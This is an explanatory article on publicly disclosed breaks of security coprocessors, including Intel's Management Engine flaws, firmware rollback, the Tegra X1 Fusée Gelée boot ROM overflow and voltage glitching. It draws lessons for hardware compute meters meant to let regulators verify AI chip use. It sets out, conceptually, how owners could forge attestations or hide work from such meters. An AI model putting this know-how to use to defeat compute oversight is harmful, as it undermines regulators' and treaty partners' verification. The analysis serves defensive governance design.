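# How security coprocessors have been broken, from Intel's Management Engine to Nvidia's Tegra boot ROM, and what the record implies for metering AI chips

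## What a security coprocessor protects, and what a compute meter would ask of it

A security coprocessor is a small, separate processor inside a larger chip. It checks the chip's firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) before that firmware runs, protects secret keys, and gives outsiders evidence of the chip's state. Intel builds one into most of its platforms, called the Converged Security and Management Engine, or Management Engine for short. AMD's equivalent is the Platform Security Processor. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which train and run many of the largest AI models, contain several security coprocessors.

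A chip's root of trust is the hardware, code and keys that every later security check relies on and that nothing else checks. An attacker who takes it over can run any firmware and still have the chip report that nothing is wrong.

Researchers in AI governance have proposed also using these parts as compute meters, which would count the work an AI chip does and sign records of it for an outside verifier, such as a regulator or the other party to a treaty. A meter would have to work even when the chip's owner wants to defeat it. Security researchers and hobbyists have been breaking security coprocessors in public for more than a decade, and their results are the best available evidence on how long such a meter would stay trustworthy.

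### From power-on to a signed report

Secure boot is a chain in which each stage of start-up checks the next stage's digital signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. The manufacturer holds a secret signing key and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that firmware came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has altered it since. The Management Engine in Intel's Tiger Lake platform is a well-documented example of the whole chain (Intel, 2022).

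When the machine receives power, the engine's processor starts with the boot ROM, the first code a chip runs. Intel fixes this code in the silicon at manufacture and cannot patch it afterwards. The boot ROM copies the engine's firmware from a flash memory chip on the motherboard into memory inside the engine, then checks it. The firmware comes with a signature and a public key. Because an attacker could supply both, the boot ROM contains a hash of the correct public key, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the key changes. The ROM uses the supplied key to check the signature only if the key matches this fingerprint. The signing key never leaves a secured Intel facility, and Intel makes a new one for each major generation.

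Settings and secrets that vary between chips are stored in fuses, which are bits that can be programmed only once. Intel burns some fuses in its own factory, including those that hold each chip's unique secret keys and those that set which signing key the ROM accepts. Hasarfaty and Moyal explained in a 2019 conference talk, *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*, that the factory fuses also disable the debug signing key on production chips. The computer maker burns more fuses before sale, including a hash of its own public key, which extends the chain to the software that starts the main processor.

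If the signature is valid, the boot ROM starts a second stage that Intel can update in the field. That stage checks and loads the engine's operating system, which then checks the drivers and applications. A valid signature shows only who approved the code, so approved code with a mistake in it still passes every check. An attacker who exploits the mistake after start-up doesn't need to forge a signature.

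Signatures also stay valid after the manufacturer has fixed a flaw. If version 4 of the firmware closes a hole in version 3, version 3 still has a valid signature, so anyone able to write to the flash chip could reopen the hole by restoring the old version, an attack called rollback. Intel guards against this with a security version number. The new firmware burns fuses that record the higher number, and early in every later start-up the engine compares the firmware's number with the fuses and rejects any firmware with a lower number. Intel introduced this hardware check in version 12 of the engine and left it to computer makers to enable it. A separate check in the update software stops downgrades by someone with administrator rights, but not by someone who rewrites the flash chip directly.

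Stored data has the same weakness. The engine keeps its files in the flash chip, outside its own silicon. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the files, and an integrity check detects any change, but a complete old copy still decrypts and passes the check because it was once genuine. To detect the substitution, the engine needs a monotonic counter, a number that can only go up, to check how recent the files are.

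A chip needs attestation as well as secure boot to show anyone outside the machine what it is running. Attestation is a signed statement of the chip's identity and current software that someone remote can check. On Tiger Lake, the boot ROM derives a private key for the firmware from the chip's fused secret and the firmware's version number, so an update with a higher version number gets a new key. The ROM issues a certificate for the key, then erases its working copy of the fused secret before any firmware runs.

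Nvidia's H100 GPU follows the same pattern, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found when they reconstructed the largely undocumented process. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. At start-up the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (hashes of the code) to derive an attestation key, the secret key that signs its attestations. The verifier then works through these steps:

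- It collects a chain of five certificates that links the attestation key to Nvidia's own root certificate.
- It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
- It requests the signed report, which contains 64 records of measurements, and checks the signature.
- It compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver version, and rejects the GPU if any of them differ.

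The verifier never examines the chip itself. A valid report proves that whoever produced it had a valid attestation key, so anyone who extracts the key can sign any report they like on an ordinary computer.

### A compute meter on the same parts

No working compute meter exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) placed on-chip metering in the second-lowest of four readiness grades, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack prototypes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic design, in which a chip measures its own activity, signs the measurements with a private key unique to the device, and sends them to a verifier who already has the matching public key. Such a meter has five parts, each of which must provide a different guarantee.

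| Part | What it must guarantee | What the owner gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | It counts all relevant work, and the owner cannot pause or reset it | Work that appears in no record |
| Firmware that reads the counter | Only approved, current code runs | A false report from a correct count |
| Attestation key | It exists only inside this chip | Reports with any figure, from any computer |
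| Stored log | It survives loss of power and never goes backwards | A return to an earlier, lower total |
| Remote verifier | It knows of every chip, demands fresh reports and follows up missing ones | Old reports that pass as new, and chips that never report |

The counter is the part of a meter that existing chips come closest to having. The H100 already has performance counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But engineers added them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset them. Ansari considers a meter built on these counters the cheapest design and the weakest against a determined opponent. Nvidia also switches the counters off when confidential computing mode, the mode that provides attestation, is fully on, because activity counts could reveal what a customer is computing (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025,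 *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). A separate developer mode turns them back on. A meter would need either its own counter or a change to this arrangement.

Keeping the log is difficult because an AI chip performs far too many operations to save each new total to flash memory, which is slow to write and wears out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total at intervals, perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it one last time if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could cut the power 59 minutes after each save and keep nearly all of the work off the record while losing almost no computing time. Rounding the total up at every restart would also counter this. Burning one fuse per unit would make the count impossible to reverse, but a chip has a limited number of fuses, so this method suits only rare events.

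The verifier can prevent the owner from resending an old report by including a fresh random challenge in each request. This does not help with chips the verifier doesn't know about, so it also needs a register of which chips exist and who holds them, and a rule for what happens when one stops reporting.

### When the owner is the adversary

Manufacturers built most of these protections for people who want them to work. A laptop's owner wants its security coprocessor to resist malware and thieves. A company that rents a cloud server wants protection from other tenants and from the cloud provider, which confidential computing is designed to provide. On Nvidia's recent chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware encrypts the tenant's memory with keys that the host never holds, and attestation lets the tenant verify the software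 before trusting it with data.

Of the two cases, the cloud one is closer to metering because it treats the machine's operator as hostile. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker may control the host's operating system and boot firmware, rewrite the GPU's firmware, tamper with traffic between processor and GPU, and pull the GPU out of its slot. The model excludes opening the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. Nertney and Mandakolathur similarly include basic physical attacks and exclude sophisticated ones. For the Management Engine, Intel also excludes attacks that modify the package.

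The owner of a chip with a compute meter would have administrator rights, physical access to the circuit board and as much time as an attack takes. Several assumptions that are reasonable in the cloud would therefore no longer hold.

In the cloud, the tenant's software runs inside the machine and helps the defender by checking the attestation and withholding the data if something is wrong. With a compute meter, the adversary controls every program on the machine, and the only defender is a remote verifier who sees signed numbers.

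Confidential computing does not guarantee that the service will stay available, because a provider that cuts the power only loses a customer. But the operator of a metered chip could hide work with a well-timed power cut or by blocking the network connection.

Gu and colleagues also note that probing a modern GPU package carries a high risk of destroying it. That risk is a much stronger deterrent to someone after the data in one particular chip than to an owner with thousands of identical chips, who can ruin a few dozen while learning how to attack the rest. The owner can keep trying for as long as the chips are in service, which O'Gara and colleagues put at around three years for AI accelerators.

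*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that commercial security features are typically not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. It describes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the chip's owner spends little on attacks and is very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, the owner will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial one, the owner will spend a great deal and does not mind being discovered. A domestic company with a reporting duty probably belongs in one of the first two settings, while a state that has decided to leave an agreement belongs in the third.

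Game-console makers already have to secure their hardware against its owners, some of whom want to run copied games or their own software. The Nintendo Switch and the Xbox One are therefore closer precedents for a compute meter than most business hardware is.

Owners with the board on a workbench can also attack the chip's power supply. A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and its electrical signals have to settle before the next step begins. They settle more slowly at a lower voltage. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage so that a signal arrives late and the processor skips an instruction or uses a wrong value. Most glitches do nothing or crash the chip, but one that lands while the boot ROM is checking a signature can make the ROM accept firmware it should have rejected. The attacker restarts the chip and tries again, usually with automated equipment,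 until an attempt succeeds.

Voltage glitching does not require a bug in the boot ROM, so even careful code review will not rule it out. Designers can add circuits that detect the voltage disturbance, and Intel has included them in the Management Engine since the Alder Lake generation.

### Four questions about any break

How much a break would damage a metering scheme depends on whether the manufacturer can patch it, whether it works on every chip in a class, whether it needs physical access to each chip, and whether an inspector would notice it.

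A manufacturer can fix flaws in updatable firmware by issuing a corrected version, raising the security version number and moving the chips to new keys. A hostile owner will decline the update, so the fix works only if the verifier refuses reports from the old version. Film streaming already works this way. Once Intel revokes the old keys, content providers can stop serving machines that have not updated.

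A flaw is unpatchable if it lies in the boot ROM or the circuitry, because the manufacturer can fix it only in newly made chips. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a public catalogue of threats to embedded devices, explains that designers make a root of trust unchangeable so that attackers cannot alter it, which also prevents the manufacturer from correcting the code or replacing a leaked key. Affected devices stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. For AI chips, that could mean giving up on metering a whole generation.

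Once somebody finds a class-wide break on one chip, attackers can use it on every chip of that design without repeating the hard part. Shared secrets are a common cause. In MITRE's example, a family of Siemens industrial controllers all carry the same cryptographic material, so an attacker who learns to use it on one can prepare altered firmware for the others. Intel's chips have unique keys in their fuses, but PT SWARM's *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* notes that the same key encrypts those fuses across a whole chip generation. If an attacker has to extract a unique key from each chip, each success yields only one identity, which the verifier can revoke. Until the verifier finds out, though, the attacker can use that identity to sign any number of false reports.

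The work needed to attack a whole cluster depends on whether the attack requires physical access to each chip. O'Gara and colleagues put the size of a frontier training cluster at more than 100,000 H100s. If an attack took one hour of skilled work per chip, 100,000 chips would take 100,000 hours, or roughly fifty people working for a year. That is expensive but within reach of a state or a large company, and repetition makes the work cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues also cite press reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. An attack that runs entirely in software takes little more work for the whole cluster than for a single chip.

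Hardware can be useful without being impregnable. A tamper-evident device does not prevent interference, but it lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that interference has happened. CNAS suggests that this could be enough where occasional inspections are possible, and Ansari argues that it is the right standard for metering, by analogy with the seals and visits of nuclear safeguards. Physical attacks differ a good deal in the traces they leave. Glitching may require soldering on wires or removing components, which an inspector could find if the owner has not repaired the board. A software attack leaves no mark on the hardware. Someone who has extracted an attestation key can throw the ruined chip away and go on signing reports in its name, and an inspector would catch this only by asking to see every chip on the register. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner does not mind being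 caught, and the verifier learns from signs of tampering only that the meter no longer works.

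## Intel's Management Engine, 2009 to 2017: firmware flaws and unsigned code

Intel first built the Management Engine into a network controller in 2005 to run Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's IT staff restart a PC, operate it or reinstall its software over the network. *Intel ME*, a 2017 conference talk by Skochinsky and Corna, describes how Intel then gave the same small processor more jobs, such as controlling fans and clock speeds and protecting encryption keys. By version 11, in 2015, the engine had an x86 processor core and an operating system based on MINIX, and it helped check the computer's start-up firmware.

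Since 2009 the engine has sat in the Platform Controller Hub, a chip that carries almost all traffic between the main processor and external devices. Researchers partly disagree about how much it can reach from there. Ermolov and Goryachy (2017), in *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, describe its access to the computer's data as virtually unlimited, extending to network packets, USB devices and images on the graphics card. Skochinsky and Corna agree that the engine can read and write main memory, but they note that the hardware can block some regions, and they think the engine needs help from the computer's own firmware or drivers to reach most other devices. On either account, it runs separately from the operating system, and on some machines it keeps running while the computer is asleep.

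Some owners wanted the engine out of their machines, but removing it proved difficult. Before version 6, an owner could disable it by changing a few values in the flash chip. From version 6 on, the PC shuts down after 30 minutes if the boot ROM finds no firmware with a valid Intel signature in the flash chip. On machines from 2015 onwards, the engine also prepares the hardware and starts the main processor. These machines do not start at all without valid engine firmware, according to *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, an article from Positive Technologies, the security company where Ermolov and Goryachy worked.

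Owners could still remove much of the firmware. Intel signs it in separate parts, and the table that lists the parts has only a checksum, so deleting one part leaves the signatures on the others valid. Corna wrote a program to delete parts this way, which cut a 5-megabyte image to 84 kilobytes on the generation before version 11 and left about 330 kilobytes on version 11. The owner lost AMT, protected video playback and some other features, but the computer still worked. Owners could delete a compute meter in an optional module just as easily, unless the designers made the chip unable to compute without the meter.

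### Code inside the chipset, 2009

Processors rank software by privilege in levels called rings. Applications run in ring 3 and the core of the operating system in ring 0. Researchers had already added rings -1 and -2 for software with still more control. Tereshkin and Wojtczuk (2009), of the security company Invisible Things Lab, added ring -3 for the Management Engine and showed how to put their own code in the engine in a talk called *Introducing Ring -3 Rootkits*. A rootkit is malicious software that hides from the rest of the system.

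At the time, the engine used 16 megabytes of the computer's main memory for its code and data, and the chipset blocked the main processor from the addresses where that memory normally appeared. The chipset could also remap memory, giving it a second set of addresses when devices occupied the first. Tereshkin and Wojtczuk used remapping to make the engine's memory appear at an unblocked address, and wrote to it from the operating system.

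The researchers attached their code to a routine that the engine ran frequently, even with AMT switched off. The code could read and write the main processor's memory, had a link to the network card and stayed active while the computer slept. It worked on Intel's Q35 chipset but not on the newer Q45, and it could not reach memory that a hypervisor had protected with Intel's hardware for restricting device access. Skochinsky and Corna add that an attacker had to inject the code again after every restart, because the boot ROM rejected altered firmware in the flash chip. The attack worked despite secure boot because it changed the code after the check.

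An update to the BIOS, the computer's start-up firmware, fixed the flaw. Tereshkin and Wojtczuk replied that malware could reinstall the older BIOS without the user's consent, though this would require one extra restart. In later versions Intel encrypted the engine's share of main memory and kept a checksum for each page of it, so that the engine would detect any change.

### A login that accepted an empty answer, May 2017

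The next serious flaw was a programming mistake in AMT's login. When an administrator connects, the engine's web server sends a challenge. The administrator's browser sends back an answer calculated from the challenge and the password, and the server checks it against its own calculation. *Silent Bob is Silent*, a paper from the security company Embedi, explains that the server compared only as many characters as the visitor had sent, so it accepted an empty answer without comparing anything.

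Every firmware line from version 6 to 11.6 contained the mistake. Intel (2017) rated its severity 9.8 out of 10 where a company had set up AMT for network use. Consumer PCs with consumer firmware and servers running Intel's separate server firmware did not have the flaw. An attacker could do everything AMT lets an administrator do, including control the keyboard and screen and choose what the machine starts from, but could not run code inside the engine.

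Finding the flaw did not take exceptional resources. Embedi came across it during a side project, and the security company Tenable used Intel's advisory to work it out independently, as it describes in *Rediscovering the Intel AMT Vulnerability*. Attackers also used the flaw. In January 2022 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to NIST's *CVE-2017-5689 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database.

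For a compute meter, the login flaw matters mainly because it shows how long an elementary error can survive in signed firmware. An owner already has the administrator's password and gains little by bypassing it. The repair is more instructive because an administrator could undo it by installing a higher-numbered version. Two corrected releases of version 11.0 blocked downgrades in software, but according to Aqua Security's vulnerability database, they allowed a move to an early release of version 11.6 that contained the flaw, since that counted as an upgrade.

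### An undocumented off switch, August 2017

Until 2017 outsiders could not read version 11's firmware, because it was compressed and Intel had not published the tables needed to unpack it. Sklyarov, Ermolov and Goryachy of Positive Technologies reconstructed the tables. They also examined a leaked copy of the configuration software that Intel supplies to motherboard makers and found a setting with the comment "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". High Assurance Platform is a security programme of the US National Security Agency, as The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) reported.

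With this setting on, the engine prepares the hardware and starts the main processor as usual. Its bring-up module, which handles this early work and normally launches the engine's other programs, then waits in a loop and launches nothing more. Intel told the researchers that it had made the change for equipment makers whose customer was evaluating the government programme, had done only limited testing of the mode, and did not officially support it.

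Owners could use the setting on their own machines. At least one company, Purism, sold laptops with most of the engine turned off, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel to Deploy Management Engine Lock to Prevent Disabling, Rollback* (2017). Purism's founder pointed out that this did not remove the engine, since every Intel processor then on sale still required its firmware. The researchers also warned that the setting gave no protection against flaws in the boot ROM, the core of the operating system or the bring-up module, where they made their next discovery, because all three run before the engine stops.

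Anyone who could write to the right part of the flash chip could change this setting without breaking a signature or exploiting a flaw. A similar mode in an AI chip would let its owner turn off the meter with the manufacturer's own tools. The verifier would notice that reports had stopped, but would need to know about the mode to tell its use from a fault.

### How a settings file led to unsigned code, November 2017

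Intel signs almost everything the engine reads, directly or indirectly, so Ermolov and Goryachy looked for exceptions. They first considered a device that imitates the flash chip, supplying genuine data for the signature check and altered data afterwards. The firmware guarded against this by copying the data before checking it and comparing anything it read a second time with the first copy.

The engine's own file system was a better target, because many privileged programs kept their settings there. Intel verified the engine's code but did not sign a file that held settings for a debugging device. The bring-up module copied this file into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit, so a file that was too long spilled into neighbouring memory (a buffer overflow).

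Version 11 had several defences against overflows, and the researchers had to get past each of them.

| Defence | What it should have done | Why it did not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canary: a random value next to the address where a function returns | Reveal the overflow when the function ends, so that the engine stops the program | The overflow also reached a pointer that determined where later parts of the file would go, which gave the attacker control before the check |
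| Non-executable stack | Keep injected data from running as code | The researchers chained together fragments of Intel's own approved code |
| Random placement of code in memory | Keep an attacker from knowing where those fragments are | Version 11 did not have it |
| Separate permissions for each program | Confine the damage to one program | The bring-up module could create programs, set their permissions and check their signatures |

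Because of the bring-up module's privileges, a local mistake gave the researchers control of the engine. Once they controlled the module that checked signatures, they could start their own program with any permissions they wanted.

Ermolov and Goryachy then used their access to turn on a hardware debugging mode that Intel reserves for itself. This let them follow the engine's code as it ran, read the memory of every program, including the core of the operating system, and control about 50 devices inside the chipset that only the engine can fully reach. The Register's *Intel's management engine* (2017) reported that the debugging connection once needed specialised equipment but has been available through a USB port since the Skylake generation of 2015. In August 2018 the team published a working demonstration for a small Apollo Lake PC. It required physical access to the machine, according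 to Paganini's *Experts published a PoC code for Intel Management Engine JTAG flaw* (2018).

Debug access did not automatically expose the chip's fused keys. In version 12, at least, opening the debug interface makes those keys unavailable and wipes the engine's memory, as Hasarfaty and Moyal explain. Researchers later extracted Intel's root keys by other means.

The unsigned-code flaw affected only some of the processors in Intel's advisory. Intel (2017) published the advisory, INTEL-SA-00086, on 20 November after reviewing all of the engine's firmware. It lists the first eight generations of Core processors, but the first five are included only because of separate flaws in AMT. The overflow that let unsigned code run was in version 11 of the engine's firmware and in the matching firmware for servers and low-power chips. It affected the sixth and seventh generations of Core, part of the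 eighth, and several Xeon, Atom, Pentium and Celeron lines, which together made up a large share of what Intel had sold since 2015.

According to the timeline in the researchers' paper, Intel learned of the problem on 27 June and took almost five months to publish a fix. Positive Technologies' *Buffer Overflow in Intel Management Engine* (2017) gives 26 July as the date Intel received the details, just under four months before the fix.

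### Why impersonation matters most

Intel warns in its advisory that a successful attacker could impersonate the engine, "thereby impacting local security feature attestation validity". Most victims of a break-in would worry less about this than about stolen files, but it would be the main worry for someone who relies on a compute meter, because a remote verifier sees only the attestation.

The security developer Matthew Garrett (2017) explained on his blog mjg59 how an attacker who controls the engine could deceive a remote service about a computer's software. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records measurements of the software during start-up and can sign them for a remote service. The engine supplies the first measurement, and each later stage measures the next. An attacker who controls the engine can replace the firmware and still send the TPM the original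 firmware's measurement. The TPM then signs this false measurement with its genuine key. Companies that used these signed measurements to decide which machines could access sensitive material could no longer rely on them.

On many machines Intel runs the TPM as a program on the engine itself, which makes the attack more damaging. The attacker can copy the TPM's private keys, take over the computer's cryptographic identity, and then produce reports with any measurements at any time. Garrett concluded that unless a company had kept physical control of a machine for its entire life, it could not know whether a report came from that machine or from someone with its keys.

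Either attack would falsify a compute meter's reports without altering the counter. One badly checked settings file could allow both attacks if the code that reads the file can also access the key.

### Putting the old firmware back

Intel's update fixed the overflow, and an updated machine could get new attestation keys from Intel's servers. But on the day of the researchers' conference talk, Positive Technologies (2017) pointed out that an attacker who could write to the engine's part of the flash chip could restore a vulnerable version, because the boot ROM did not check version numbers. Garrett therefore called the update "pretty pointless" and thought that people who depended on their machines' low-level security would probably have to buy new ones.

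Owners have since used the downgrade to disable Boot Guard, an Intel feature that lets a computer maker restrict a machine to start-up firmware the maker has signed. Boot Guard can block coreboot, an open-source replacement for that firmware. coreboot's *Intel BootGuard bypass on Skylake/Kabylake* documents a tool that disables it by combining the old engine firmware with the 2017 flaw. Boot Guard's settings are stored in fuses, which nobody can reset, but the engine uses a copy in memory, which the tool alters. A compute meter that stored its total in fuses would have the same weakness if firmware under the owner's control read the fuses and wrote the report.

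Unlike Boot Guard, a remote verifier has a partial defence against downgrades. The engine's keys depend on its firmware version, so a verifier that accepts only the newest keys should reject reports from a downgraded engine. But the owner could run the old firmware while the chip works and restore the new firmware before the next report is due. The counter would have to run correctly under both versions.

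Only the fuse-based version check in version 12 stopped the downgrade itself. TechPowerUp reported the check in December 2017, and Hasarfaty and Moyal presented it in August 2019. A white paper on a later flaw (Intel, 2020) lists no such hardware check for the chipsets of sixth- and seventh-generation Core processors or for the main Xeon Scalable server chipset. The Apollo Lake chips had one, but it worked only if the computer maker had enabled it during manufacture. On the chipsets for version 12, the check still needed support in the maker's BIOS, which not every maker supplied promptly. Checkmarx's 2020 entry, *CVE-2020-8336*, records that Lenovo added this protection against firmware rollback to some ThinkPad models.

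In June 2020, two and a half years after the patch, Intel still listed physical rollback to firmware with the 2017 flaws in its white paper as an attack that its latest updates could not prevent. Intel could fix the overflow with a firmware update, but on chips without a hardware version check, a hostile owner could reinstall the old firmware and exploit the flaw for as long as the chip worked.

In 2018 Intel disclosed that an attacker with physical access could bypass the Management Engine's protection against replay (the reuse of old stored data) and tamper with its file system. Version 11 was among the affected versions.

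Version 12 also removed most of what had made the overflow damaging. Hasarfaty and Moyal report that the bring-up module can no longer create programs or reach the root keys, the attestation keys or the debugging hardware. Intel moved the vulnerable pointer to memory that programs cannot write to, and strengthened the canary. In 2019 Intel was still evaluating random placement of code, because the engine has so little memory.

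### Intel's answer, and an owner who wants to cheat

Intel has maintained that an attacker needs local or physical access to use the unsigned-code flaw. According to its support page, the attacker must connect a programming device to the flash chip if the computer maker has locked the chip against changes by software, as Intel recommends. If the maker has not locked it, the attacker needs only control of the operating system's kernel. Ermolov and Goryachy found that many makers failed to lock the chip, and thought a remote attack was possible if AMT was active and several other conditions held.

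Intel's answer is reasonable for ordinary users. Garrett thought the flaw was very serious for companies and for people whom skilled attackers might target, but irrelevant to almost everyone else. However, an owner trying to defeat a compute meter already meets all of Intel's conditions. In a February 2020 update to its guidance, Intel (2019) advised users to keep physical possession of their computers, which helps against a thief or a spy but is no use to a verifier who distrusts the owner.

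The severity ratings reflect the same assumption about the attacker. The login flaw scored 9.8 because a stranger could exploit it over a network, although it would give a hostile owner almost nothing. The flaw that allowed unsigned code scored 8.2, partly because the attacker first needed high privileges on the machine. Anyone running a metering scheme who used these scores to decide which flaws to fix first would put them in the wrong order.

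Repeating the attack also took little work once Ermolov and Goryachy had done the research. Skochinsky and Corna describe rewriting the flash chip with an external programmer as quite simple, though coreboot's tool needs some preparation for each model of motherboard. A cluster owner would do that preparation once, then pay for a technician to visit each board. Where the manufacturer had left the flash unlocked, the owner could install the old firmware on every machine from the operating system, without any visits. An inspector who read out the flash chip could find the old version, unless the owner had already put the new one back.

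## The Tegra X1 boot ROM, 2018: a flaw that no update could fix

In April 2018 two groups of console hackers published a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1. Intel could write new firmware for the Management Engine, but no later software could replace the faulty code in the Tegra's boot ROM. The Tegra X1 combines processor cores and graphics on one chip and is best known for its use in the Nintendo Switch, a games console released in March 2017.

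Nintendo wanted the Switch to run only software it had signed, whatever the owner preferred, and gave it strong defences. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (Roussel-Tarbouriech, Menard and colleagues, 2019) describes an operating system that placed code at random addresses, kept data from running as code, confined applications to sandboxes and gave each system service only the permissions it needed. The hardware added a protected processor mode and a security coprocessor. All these defences depended on the boot ROM, which ran first.

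### A rescue path inside the root of trust

When a Tegra X1 receives power, a small core called the Boot and Power Management Processor starts running the boot ROM. Normally the ROM loads the next stage of software from the device's storage. That storage is empty in a newly assembled device, and a failed update can leave it with nothing valid to load, so Nvidia gave the ROM a recovery mode that accepts software over USB. One of the two April publications, fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, explains that manufacturers use this mode to install a device's first software and to rescue devices that no longer start.

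The recovery code has to be in the boot ROM because it must work when the device holds no other software. The root of trust therefore includes a USB driver, which has to interpret whatever the connected computer sends. Nvidia kept recovery mode available on finished products and relied on signatures to make it safe, so the chip would carry out a recovery command only if its signature was valid.

### A length that the other computer could set

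Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, traced the flaw to how the ROM handles routine USB requests. Temkin, a member of the hacking group ReSwitched, named the flaw Fusée Gelée. Its official identifier is CVE-2018-6242.

When a computer asks a USB device for its status, for example, it sets a maximum length for the answer. The device should send that much or all it has, whichever is less. For a few kinds of request, the ROM copied as many bytes into a buffer as the computer had asked for, even if the answer was shorter. For a two-byte answer, it could copy up to 65,535 bytes, far more than the buffer could hold. The overflow reached the memory where the processor keeps the address to return to after each function, so an attacker could redirect the processor to other code.

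The ROM received a complete recovery command before checking its signature. The attack took place between those two steps, when the attacker's code was already in the chip. The design relied on unsigned data being harmless until the chip tried to run it, which is true only if the code that receives the data has no mistakes.

Ermolov and Goryachy had to bypass several defences to exploit the overflow in Intel's Management Engine. But the Tegra X1's boot ROM had no stack canary, no random placement of code and no protection against running data as code. Temkin supposes that Nvidia left these out to save space and keep the ROM simple.

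The boot ROM normally blocks access to its own code and to secrets in the fuses before it starts the next stage. The attack was more damaging because it took control before that step. The attacker could read the keys and the ROM itself, then start the main processor at its highest level of privilege. If the chip had contained a compute meter, this one flaw would have given the owner both the firmware that reads the counter and the attestation key that signs the result.

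An owner needed only a computer, a cable and free software to run the attack. They had to repeat it each time the console started, but fail0verflow points out that it changed nothing in the console's storage, so Nintendo's existing software could not detect it. The owner could switch between Linux and Nintendo's own system.

### Why nobody could repair the consoles already sold

Nvidia designed the chip so that small patches to the boot ROM could be stored in fuses and applied at start-up. But at the end of production, manufacturers burn another fuse that blocks access to the patch fuses, which prevents owners, and also Nvidia and Nintendo, from changing the start-up code. Temkin concluded that the boot ROM could not be updated once a device was in a consumer's hands, and suggested that people switch to other devices where they could. Nintendo had sold about 17.8 million Switch consoles by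 the end of March 2018, and all of them had the flaw.

NVIDIA said in *Security Notice* 4660 (2018) that the flaw did not affect the Tegra X2, later Tegra chips or its GPUs. The break is therefore not direct evidence about the chips in AI data centres, but it does show the risk of putting a complicated rescue path into code that the manufacturer cannot correct.

Manufacturers could not remove the flaw from the silicon, but some could still block access to it. Cisco (2018) found the Tegra X1 in some of its own products and released updates that permanently disabled their recovery mode, so an attacker could no longer reach the faulty code. Because a hostile owner would refuse such an update, the maker of a metered chip would have to disable recovery mode before delivery, and could then no longer use it to restore failed devices.

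Nvidia was able to use a software update to fix a flaw in its bootloader, which runs after the boot ROM. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit*, a researcher found the flaw, and it defeated secure boot on every Tegra device released by then except the Switch, which uses a different bootloader.

### A publication date set by competition

Both groups had given manufacturers time to prepare. fail0verflow reported the flaw to Google, because many Android devices used Tegra chips, and set a 90-day deadline that ended on 25 April 2018. Temkin planned to publish on 15 June, or earlier if another group released the flaw first. Palumbo reports in *Nintendo Switch Hack Released Alongside Linux Port* that Google, Nvidia and Nintendo all had advance warning. Somebody leaked the flaw on 23 April, and both groups brought their releases forward.

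The researchers also had a commercial rival, Team Xecuter, which sold modchips (small circuit boards that owners add to a console to bypass its protections) and had announced a product for the Switch. Temkin argued that publishing promptly served the public better than leaving the knowledge to people who sold it. fail0verflow had been wary of helping piracy, but thought the bug was so obvious that someone else would inevitably release it. Several people had already found it independently. The group also said that the boot ROM contained many other bugs.

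The public learned of the flaw less than fourteen months after the console went on sale, but someone could have found and used it earlier. The finders published because they wanted credit, believed in disclosure or expected a rival to go first. A company or state that found a similar flaw in its own metered chips would have none of these motives to publish.

### A second processor to restore trust

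The Switch's chip has another security processor, called TSEC, which uses Nvidia's Falcon design. According to vbe0201's *how not to provide secure access to a secret*, TSEC's original job was to run hardware-authenticated firmware early in start-up, derive a secret key and pass it to the boot processor. Hackers could not alter this firmware, but they had little reason to try, because they could run it unchanged and copy the key.

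After the boot ROM was broken, Nintendo used TSEC to try to regain some control over start-up. TSEC was harder to break, and hexkyz and SciresM (2021), who eventually did it, called the work one of the most intricate challenges they had taken on. Nintendo had in effect used a software update to add a second root of trust after the chip's first one failed, and this delayed attackers.

TSEC's original arrangement would be a poor model for a meter. A sealed processor might keep an attestation key secret and still sign false totals if it accepts them from software the owner controls. The count would have to come from inside the protected part.

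### The corrected chip and the route that remained

The boot ROM locks itself against reading just before it starts the next stage, so hackers had to get round the lock before they could study the code. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) reports that several researchers independently used voltage glitching to make the processor skip the instruction that sets the lock. Others used glitching to skip the signature check on the next stage, which let them run their own code without any bug in the USB driver.

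Nvidia could protect chips still in production by burning a patch into their fuses before sale, as Temkin recommended. It also had a revised chip, the Tegra X1+. LineageOS's *Nintendo Switch v2 [Tablet]* lists the Switch with that chip as released on 20 September 2019, about seventeen months after the disclosure.

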